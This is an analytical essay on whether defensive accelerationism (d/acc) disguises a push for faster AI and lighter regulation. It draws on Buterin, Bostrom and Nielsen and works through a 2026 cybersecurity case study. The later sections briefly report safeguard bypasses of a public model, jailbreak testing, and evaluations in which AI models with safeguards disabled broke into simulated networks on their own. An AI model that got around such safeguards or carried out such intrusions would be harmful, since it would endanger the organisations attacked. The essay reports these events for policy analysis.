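# Defensive accelerationism as cover for faster AI and weaker regulation

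## What defensive accelerationism is, and what the charge against it says

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a view about which technologies people should develop first. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, set it out in November 2023. He wants technology to keep advancing fast, but wants priority given to technologies that protect people and spread power more widely. He wrote with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, and AI remains the hardest case for the idea. One charge against d/acc is that this priority seldom stops anyone from doing anything, so the label mostly makes faster AI development and opposition to regulating it look responsible.

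### The manifesto and e/acc

The exchange started with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published on 16 October 2023. It is a long series of short declarations, most of them beginning "We believe". Andreessen argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can sustain it, because rich countries are losing population and resources run into limits. In his account, markets turn new technology into wealth and the wealth into more technology. He uses "accelerationism" to mean deliberately pushing this spiral along so that it never stops.

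He applies this to AI without adjustment. He considers AI a universal problem solver and describes the deaths it would have prevented, had it not been slowed down, as "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas includes "existential risk" (the risk that something wipes out humanity or ruins its future for good), "tech ethics" and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold a technology back until they have good grounds to think it safe. He never names a kind of technology that should be delayed. The manifesto is close to a pure case of unconditional techno-optimism, the view that more technology, sooner, is good in general.

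Andreessen's list of "patron saints" opens with @BasedBeffJezos, the Twitter account of Guillaume Verdon. As Beff Jezos, Verdon is the best-known voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technological progress, especially in AI, should go as fast as possible. It began in 2022 as something close to an in-joke. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Beff Jezos introduced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several readers asked what it was. A year and a half later, it had the support of Andreessen, a famous investor. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, his manifesto only formalized a position that had already caught on among tech executives and e/acc posters.

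### Buterin's reply

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees with much of this. He includes a life-expectancy chart on which the First World War, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as brief drops in a rising line, and he thinks even a decade's delay would do enormous harm. He also complains that American drug regulators are too slow.

Buterin's disagreement is about the direction of technological progress. He argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, that some can undo the damage others cause, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead people to develop the right ones. He credits the ozone layer's recovery to governments signing the Montreal Protocol. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he explained the cartoons at the head of the essay. In the accelerationist version, a person runs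 from a bear along a single road towards a bright castle. In Buterin's version, the bear is still there, but the road forks and one branch leads to a dark castle. The person will be eaten if they stand still, but running without checking where the road leads may be no better.

Buterin thinks the choice of direction matters most with AI. It may be a new kind of mind that overtakes ours, rather than a tool like earlier inventions, and it could kill everyone. It could also let a tiny elite run a whole country, because robot armies and automated surveillance would replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an order. Because he fears dictatorship, Buterin disagrees with many people who share his fear of extinction. Their remedies tend to put one company, board or world body in charge of the most powerful systems, and he sees "far too many plans to save the world" that depend on a small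 group using extreme power wisely.

d/acc is his alternative. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", and he asks readers to start with defence. What he has in mind is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy or cheap it is to attack compared with defending against the attack. Some inventions tilt that balance towards the attacker and some towards the defender. A world that favours defenders is safer, and Buterin thinks it is also easier to govern freely; he credits Switzerland's mountains with part of its success at running itself through local cantons and referendums. "Differential" points to an older idea, differential technological development, which in Nick Bostrom's version has two halves, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin keeps both halves at least on paper, since he writes that offence-favouring technologies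 "should be discouraged".

The remaining d's concern who controls the protection. In *d/acc*, a follow-up that also contains his proposals for restraining AI directly, Buterin (2025) considers what happens if someone pursues only part of the programme. If they drop the defence, attackers keep their advantage, and the world faces a standing risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as its protector and then stays in power permanently. Dropping decentralisation and democracy leads to central control for the sake of safety, which he says will always appeal to some people.

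The 2023 essay sorts defensive technology into four fields:

- Physical defence, which for Buterin is mainly infrastructure that survives shocks. Starlink's satellite internet kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- Biological defence. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, pays for research on far-ultraviolet light as protection against airborne disease.
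- Cyber defence, for cases where reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is. Many phones now contain a separate security chip that can stay protected even after someone hacks the rest of the phone.
- Information defence, for cases where they don't easily agree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter, displays the notes that users from across the political spectrum approve of, as opposed to the most popular ones.

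None of these four examples is a general-purpose AI model, and a company could build any of them without making AI more capable. If d/acc meant only things like these, the charge against it would have little basis. But Buterin admits that the category has blurry boundaries. He concedes that one could fairly accuse him of shoehorning when he counts tools for building consensus as "defence", and he expects some technologies to fall on both sides of the line. He answers that words like "freedom" are blurry too, and people don't give up on freedom because of it. That seems right about concepts, but a blurry rule for what to build is less reassuring, because it leaves each builder to judge their own case. By late 2026 the programme also included AI itself. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises d/acc as spreading defensive AI tools widely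 enough that no single organisation holds a decisive advantage.

Buterin was open about wanting the idea to appeal to people who build things. He wrote that the AI safety movement mostly tells AI developers to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. He tells them instead to build, and build profitably, but to be much more selective about what they build. He then lists eight existing outlooks that d/acc fits. An e/acc supporter can see it as "a subspecies of e/acc" that is more selective, and an effective altruist can see it as differential technological development under a new name. Because selectiveness is what separates this message from e/acc's, a developer who builds without being selective is left with the e/acc message.

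### The cover charge

The qualifiers "defensive" and "differential" in d/acc are meant to identify what people should not accelerate. Critics who call d/acc cover for faster AI and weaker regulation suspect that the qualifiers do little to limit what people accelerate. Their charge combines three claims that are better considered separately.

1. The qualifier rules out little. Someone who sincerely adopts d/acc will find that nearly every project they already had in mind still passes.
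2. People who want speed adopt the label. Investors, founders and lobbyists who would favour faster AI in any case describe their work as d/acc, or as def/acc, a variant that the startup investor Entrepreneur First uses for companies building defensive technology.
3. The net effect is more legitimacy for faster AI and for opposition to regulation than there would have been if nobody had coined the label.

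Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The qualifier might be strict, but people who want faster AI might adopt the label anyway and ignore the restriction. Or the qualifier might be nearly empty, but attract only vaccine researchers and cryptographers, who wouldn't use it as cover for faster AI. Even if the qualifier is loose and people do use it as cover, the net effect could still be the opposite of what the charge claims. For example, d/acc might draw a few hundred engineers out of AI companies and into air filtration, while the investors who quote it would have found another slogan without it. The claims also require different evidence. One can test the qualifier by applying Buterin's texts to hard cases, and check adoption against the record of who has used the label and for what. Judging the net effect requires a comparison with a world in which the label doesn't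 exist, so any verdict on it will be largely inference.

None of the three requires anyone to be lying. Even if Buterin means every word of his essay, and an investor honestly believes that a more capable model protects people, the label may still have the effects critics allege. Accusing particular people of bad faith would be a further claim about what they privately think, and it would need separate evidence.

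Buterin has made the same kind of argument about other people. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) disagrees with the blogger Scott Alexander about what employees should do if they think their AI company is reckless. SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the advice to quit and tell the world why. Alexander opposes it because he wants to preserve a "plan C", in which the companies that care about safety race ahead of those that don't, spend their lead on making a very powerful AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin compares this plan with a post by an American tech entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. He grants that Alexander's version is thoughtful and well meant, and calls Alexander one of his personal heroes. Still, he writes, "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing", because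 both tell the good guys to accelerate.

The charge that d/acc serves as cover closely resembles Buterin's own argument against plan C, with e/acc in place of the entrepreneur's post and d/acc in place of plan C. He can hardly object to its form. He does have a good reply on the substance, which is that plan C explicitly calls for speeding up frontier AI and d/acc does not. A critic of d/acc therefore has to show that people who act on it end up speeding up general AI anyway, which is harder than pointing to an explicit instruction, as Buterin could with plan C.

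### Who makes which part

No published text seems to contain the whole charge against d/acc. Parts of it have been published, and the clearest come from people who like d/acc.

Two days after the essay appeared, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen posted *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), a long and friendly commentary that contains most of the case that the qualifier "defensive" rules out little. Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies cleanly into offensive and defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. He thinks most technologies are in some sense dual-use. He also asks why anyone would prioritize defensive technologies. Safety is in some respects a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they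 pay, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods. He points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin says that profit will not choose the right technologies, but he appeals to developers' values and never specifies how to change the market. Nielsen also could not tell how d/acc applies to particular companies.

A day later he added his largest worry, which is about "recipes for ruin". These are technologies that could wreck a civilisation, that are trivial to make once somebody knows how, and that nobody could govern except by never discovering how to make them. If such technologies exist, he thinks d/acc is "a good start" but doesn't explain how to avoid discovering them.

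This criticism is weaker than the claim that the qualifier is empty. Nielsen finds the qualifier hard to apply and sees little to enforce it, but a vague, weakly enforced limit can still influence some people. He also thought the essay was better worked out than most of its rivals, and he is as uneasy as Buterin about arguments for slowing technology down.

The enforcement problem comes up again in *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025), a short note by someone who found Buterin's thinking close to their own. The writer thinks d/acc's success depends on followers building only what meets its criteria and giving social approval to others who do the same. If incentives favor something else, people may abandon the criteria. The note is concerned with whether such a culture could last until 2200, not with today's investors, but a founder who has to raise money next month faces the same pressure.

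Neither of these texts accuses anyone of using d/acc as cover, or connects it with opposition to regulation. There is some evidence of who has taken up the idea, but it comes without an accusation. Wiblin noted that Andreessen had approvingly shared Buterin's essay, as had an account that campaigns about the dangers of AI. 80,000 Hours advertised Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme, which paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Sharing an essay is not the same as adopting its label. Entrepreneur First did adopt the label, but its co-founder Matt Clifford had co-led the world's first AI Safety Summit the year before, so he is an awkward example of someone using it to disguise a wish for faster AI.

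Nobody appears to have published an argument for the charge's claim about net effect that is specific to d/acc. The closest published argument is Buterin's own case against plan C.

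## What "differential" would have to rule out

Differential technological development is about twenty years older than d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a paper about ways humanity might destroy itself. He argued that if a technology is feasible and would make a lot of money, governments probably can't stop people from developing it. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines, where a single breach could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and possibly in what order, so he proposed trying "to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as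 long as possible.

Bostrom took the slowing half seriously enough to propose a substantial restriction. He imagines that a laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom, at a time when destructive replicators are much easier to build than defences against them. He wants states to limit the use of assemblers and monitor compliance until reliable countermeasures are in place. If a country refuses to join, he would accept force as a last resort, which many readers will find alarming.

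Bostrom restated the idea as a formal principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to an argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the principle is to retard the development of "dangerous and harmful technologies", especially any that raise existential risk, and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that lower it. Both the 2002 and 2014 versions call for slowing harmful technologies as well as speeding up beneficial ones, but the 2002 definition was about implementing technologies and the 2014 one is about developing them, which would apply the restraint earlier, in the laboratory.

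Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the principle for governments, research funders and companies. Their model is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technology ahead of its rivals, and they propose doing the same for other risks by changing the relative timing of technologies that affect one another. Their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying it, and substitutes provide a similar benefit with less risk. Sandbrink and colleagues keep the slowing half of the principle, writing that it may be beneficial to "delay or halt" risk-increasing technologies. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink et al.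 (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, has the same phrase.

If the principle is defined by relative timing, "differential" excludes speeding up everything by the same proportion. Speeding up only a defence still counts, even if nobody slows anything down, because the defence then arrives earlier relative to the danger. A programme that only calls for speeding things up can therefore be differential, provided that its followers don't also speed up the dangerous technology.

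### Why people keep the speeding half

Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, prefers that half. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter subtitled "Speeding up to slow down disasters?", he grants that slowing can be important but thinks speeding deserves more investigation. Part of his reason is political, because researchers resist threats to their field's funding but are enthusiastic about new money for something desirable.

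He also argues from coordination. To keep a dangerous technology from existing, everyone who could build it has to abstain, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the risk and go ahead. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, even if all the others wrongly turn it down. This is a good reason to put effort into protection, but people can also support protection without giving anything up. An AI company can fund a team working on cyber defence and leave its other plans unchanged. In *Preparing for launch*, the think tank Institute for Progress wants the United States to shape AI progress by accelerating "both beneficial and defensive technologies", which an AI developer could agree to without cancelling any projects.

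Some people doubt that the slowing half is possible. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are too intertwined for anyone to inhibit only the obnoxious ones. He added that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a five-year delay would be long enough for a defence that needs three more years.

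Sandberg finds that none of the bans he reviews was watertight, but some achieved a lot. States agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed, because code is easy to copy and the internet was spreading. In his account, bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority decides. Frontier AI fits this pattern only in part. It depends on enormous data centres, but many people want it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed partial bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which he considers worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

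### A timing example

Some invented numbers show when faster AI helps the defender. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 6 units of AI progress. A defence against it needs only 4 units, but then takes 3 years to deploy because people have to manufacture it, install it and learn to use it. The table gives the dates under different policies.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
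| AI advances 1 unit a year | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year of exposure |
| AI advances 2 units a year | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years of exposure |
| 1 unit a year, deployment cut to 1 year | Year 6 | Year 5 | Defence leads by 1 year |
| 1 unit a year, then half speed after unit 4 | Year 8 | Year 7 | Defence leads by 1 year |
| Half speed from the start | Year 12 | Year 11 | Defence leads by 1 year |

If AI progress doubles in speed, the defence arrives two years sooner, and a company could truthfully advertise that. But the danger arrives three years sooner, because only AI progress was holding it back. People are then unprotected for two years instead of one.

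In this example, cutting deployment time is enough to protect people, and it places no burden on AI developers. Acceleration can therefore work without slowing anything down, as long as it speeds up the right things, which here are factories and installation crews.

Slowing AI after unit 4 also works. The defence still arrives in year 7, because the AI work it depends on is already complete, and only the danger is delayed. Slowing AI from the start gives the same one-year lead but delays the defence until year 11, along with any other benefits AI might bring. Differential slowing is therefore more attractive than general slowing, but it is also more demanding, because somebody has to notice that AI has reached unit 4 and be able to act at that point. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise say that any differential policy requires people to be able to foresee a technology's effects and influence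 its timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes viable.

An accelerationist can reply with different numbers. Suppose the danger needs 3 units of AI progress and then 4 years of work that AI doesn't speed up, such as building and testing a weapon. The defence, such as a software update, needs 6 units but no time to deploy. At 1 unit a year, the danger arrives after 7 years and the defence after 6. At 2 units a year, the danger arrives after 5.5 years and the defence after 3. Doubling the speed of AI widens the defender's lead from 1 year to 2.5, so in this case slowing AI down would make people less safe.

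The two cases differ in where the bottlenecks are. Let the defence need *F* units of AI progress and *f* years of other work, let the danger need *D* units and *d* years, and let AI advance at *s* units a year. Then

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{F - D}{s} + (f - d),$$

and a negative result is a lead for the defender. Raising *s* shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second alone. Faster AI therefore hurts the defender whenever the defence needs *less* AI progress than the danger does, because it eats up the defender's head start. It helps when the defence needs more.

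If both need the same amount, as they might with an ability that serves attackers and defenders alike, the speed of AI doesn't affect how long the exposure lasts. All that matters is who can use the ability sooner. This complicates Bostrom's remark in the 2002 paper that developments which advance offence and defence equally are "neutral from a security perspective". Such a development favours attackers for three years if they can use it at once and defenders need that long.

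The formula leaves out a good accelerationist reply, that AI might speed up the other work as well. If doubling the speed of AI also halved deployment time, the danger in the first case would arrive in year 3 and the defence after 3.5 years, so exposure would fall to six months. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider a real version of this question, whether it would be good for AI to accelerate AI research. They think it depends partly on whether defences arrive before the capabilities they are meant to counter, and partly on human institutions, which may not speed up when AI does. Forecasting could help defenders if it is easier to automate than weapons work. Safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. They also allow that rapid progress might push governments to act sooner.

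The first case may favour speed too much, partly because it includes only one danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about combining light regulation with defensive acceleration because defences would have to be good enough in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, and a lead in one domain does not protect the others. The case also assumes that protection takes the same effort however widely people use the dangerous technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a way to drop that assumption, in which a harmful technology becomes safe at some rate and the rate can fall as use grows. Waiting then gives people time to learn about the harm and also to fix it while it is still small.

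Exposure to one danger also has to be weighed against exposure to others. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends getting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) early. He thought it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous interval between replicators and defences against them. Nielsen points out that by this reasoning, building superintelligence was itself differential technological development. He doesn't find the reasoning obvious, because superintelligence might help the replicators more than the defences. But he now thinks it at least plausible that the world will need superintelligence for protection.

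In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On his figures, delay would raise total risk only if the other risks that a safe superintelligence could remove add up to more than about one point a year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add only about 0.0001 points a year, far too little to justify hurrying, but engineered pandemics might conceivably add enough. The figures are rough guesses, as McAleese says, but they show what someone would have to believe to prefer speed.

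Bostrom still leans towards speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers mainly the interests of people now alive, most of whom will otherwise die of ordinary causes, and finds that they should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to human-level general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The slowing half of the principle he coined remains only as that brief pause, and he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom thus faces an accusation close to the one against d/acc.

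Which of these cases is realistic depends on facts about particular technologies. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, almost nobody estimates how long an advanced AI would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need. People who say that faster AI favours defence, or the opposite, are usually guessing at *F*, *D*, *f* and *d*.

### Four tests of whether the qualifier binds

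The principle can support either speed or restraint, so calling a programme "differential" doesn't show that anyone is holding back. To establish whether anyone is, it helps to ask whether the programme rules out building anything, what baseline it uses, who decides what counts as defensive, and who loses something.

The name for what should be slowed has to be specific enough that some real project falls under it. Bostrom's biological weapons and unregulated assemblers are specific enough, and so is slowing AI after unit 4, which identifies the last two units as what to hold back. "Offensive technology" is too vague because hardly anyone describes their own work that way. Buterin's statement that offence-favouring technologies "should be discouraged" is only a start, and he has conceded that he proposed no way to slow the bad ones.

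The timing example raises the question of which baseline to use. Doubling AI speed delivers the defence sooner than before but later relative to the danger, and only its timing relative to the danger matters for safety. Another baseline to check is what the developer would have done anyway. If a company had already planned a more capable model and later calls it defensive, the label changes only how the model is described.

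Deciding what is defensive is hard even for people with no stake in the answer. Nielsen's 2024 notes include the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looks purely defensive. Many analysts thought it would make the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more likely to strike first. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) among the things not to develop, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Sandberg describes the case of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist who worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors, who had no product to sell, saw no reason to stop him publishing, and American engineers then used his book in building a stealth bomber.

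Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. That is a serious limitation for a programme whose hardest case is AI. Nielsen advises getting independent evaluations from diverse sources and repeating them regularly. By contrast, Bostrom's 2002 paper makes an exception for advances that help offence and defence equally, counting them as advantageous if they come from "countries we identify as responsible". This lets the people who gain from the exception decide who qualifies for it.

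The last question is whether the qualifier has led anyone building powerful AI to give something up, such as a product, an early release date or an investor. If none of them has, the qualifier isn't restraining them. This test doesn't apply to everyone who adopts d/acc. A vaccine researcher gives up nothing by adopting it, and the vaccine is no less useful.

Market pressure alone is sometimes enough to make companies improve safety. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in its first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Passengers could see the danger and faced it themselves. When the harm falls on strangers, or is slow, diffuse or hard to measure, customers have much less reason to pay for safety. A developer who turns down a profitable but dangerous project then bears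 the whole financial loss, and a competitor may build it anyway.

This is why it matters to Nielsen that Buterin doesn't specify how the market would need to change. Nielsen suggests that a tax on AI could respond to the harm it does, much as a price on carbon does for emissions. Such a tax would charge developers for the risks they create. He also thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the makers of Covid vaccines had earned ten times the profit. Larger rewards would give people a reason to build defences even if they don't especially care about defence. Without some such change, developers who sincerely follow d/acc are at a disadvantage because they limit what they build, while others can use the label without limiting themselves.

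## Why general AI capability can be counted as defence

A company that trains general-purpose AI can escape this disadvantage and still call its work defensive by arguing that the model itself protects people. A model that reads code well can find flaws in software, and defenders who find a flaw first can fix it. A stronger model finds more flaws, so by this argument, training one is defensive work. Anyone who accepts this can follow d/acc and build frontier AI as fast as they like, even though Buterin worried most about frontier AI.

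The reasoning has some merit, and parts of it have come true, but it leaves out what has to happen after a model is trained. Defenders need the model before attackers have anything like it, and their fixes have to reach users in time. Software security in 2026 is the best available test because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to give defenders a head start and published figures on the results.

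### One ability, two uses

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it.

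Anthropic argued that "the same capabilities" that make such models dangerous in the wrong hands make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. It attributed the model's security skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and hadn't built a specialised defensive tool. Anthropic didn't use the d/acc label in the announcement, so the case is evidence about the reasoning but little evidence of who has adopted the label.

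Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. An attacker needs both, while a defender mainly needs to find the flaw. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, separates the two. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws and only one of which deals specifically with defence. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

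The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that it is better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had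 found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It may also have tried harder the second time.

The clearest improvement was therefore in exploiting flaws, the skill that matters most to attackers. This skill has some defensive value too, because exploiting a flaw confirms that it is real, and Epoch AI thinks this saved human reviewers a lot of time. But a new model's defensive value should be compared with what the same money would achieve using the previous model. By that standard, the defensive gain from Mythos Preview may have been much smaller than one would guess from the number of flaws.

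### Who gets access first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It said it didn't plan to make the model generally available and wanted better safeguards before releasing similar models at scale. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this arrangement, Project Glasswing, as a "differential access program". That seems fair, since Anthropic deliberately gave defenders access first and held back its best model despite an obvious commercial reason to sell it.

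Project Glasswing fits the "defensive" part of d/acc better than the "decentralized" part. One company chose the defenders, and many of those it named were among the world's largest technology firms. A hospital or small charity had to wait for someone else's fixes. Buterin wants defensive AI tools to be widely available, but a widely available dual-use model is also available to attackers, so letting defenders go first requires someone to control access, at least for a while.

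Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with stronger safeguards. Separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only vetted defenders received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

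So Anthropic kept back the abilities it considered most dangerous and sold the rest. The defenders' head start continued after 9 June, provided that the safeguards held. But eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. In the month before the launch, it doubled the staff working on the problem. An outside bug bounty then found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

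The US government caused the only complete withdrawal. On 12 June it imposed export controls on both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well, and some US organisations got it back only after the government gave approval on 26 June. Fable returned on 1 July. In the same post, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" of all frontier developers, so in this case it was not using its defensive argument to oppose rules.

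### How long fixes take

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and fix them.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
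|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious in that assessment | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without full assessment | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the flaws Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic also gave other explanations for the low number. Software companies customarily allow 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some fixes also appear without a public notice, so the count was probably too low.

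The backlog lasted well beyond those 90 days. The security firm VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings about five months into the project. Only 2,736 of them were in Anthropic's public disclosure ledger, and 202 of those, about 7%, were fixed. The fixed share of all findings would be a poor measure, since the total probably includes many minor or unchecked ones. Schneier found the low patch rate in the May update "weird" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw endangers the people who use the software. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders to take much of the evidence for the defensive benefit on trust.

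VulnCheck's count leaves out much of what the partners did for themselves. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the whole ledger lists as fixed. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. A stronger model finds more flaws for the volunteers to fix without adding to their number, although models may eventually do much of the patching too.

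Users then have to install the patch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national-security paper that treats AI as a dual-use technology comparable to nuclear technology, focuses on cases where this is slow. It says the software behind power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, because some systems can't stop running long enough for an update and others depend on software whose developer has gone out of business. It gives Chrome, which updates often, as an example of software that can better withstand attack. A model that finds flaws in both kinds of software could therefore make browsers safer while leaving a water company more exposed.

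### When attackers catch up

How much time defenders have depends on when attackers get the same ability. One way to estimate the attackers' delay is from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't withdraw these models or monitor their use, and people can remove many of the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and also ran them through simulated attacks on whole networks. The two open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders.

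If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. The AI Security Institute warns against that inference because the closed models in its comparison came out before that spring's jump in ability. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in July a joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, still trailed the leading American closed models. The preparation time could therefore be longer than seven months. But competitors with closed models were much closer. GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview and, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

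Four to seven months is plenty of time for a browser team that ships fixes every few weeks, but far too little for a water company that has never updated its control software.

AI models keep getting better at the attacks that defenders have to prepare for. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed it.

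Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a simulated network, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. But the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows that the ability exists, but not that a member of the public could use the ordinary version to break into a well-run company. It also shows that if OpenAI's safeguards failed, or someone else built an equivalent without them, the price would not stop many attackers.

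The test measured what the models could do, so it can't show whether defenders had them first. OpenAI withheld from the public the ability to use those skills freely. In a report on the result, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A version of the model with safeguards was already public by then, so the organisations receiving that advice had to prepare after the model's release.

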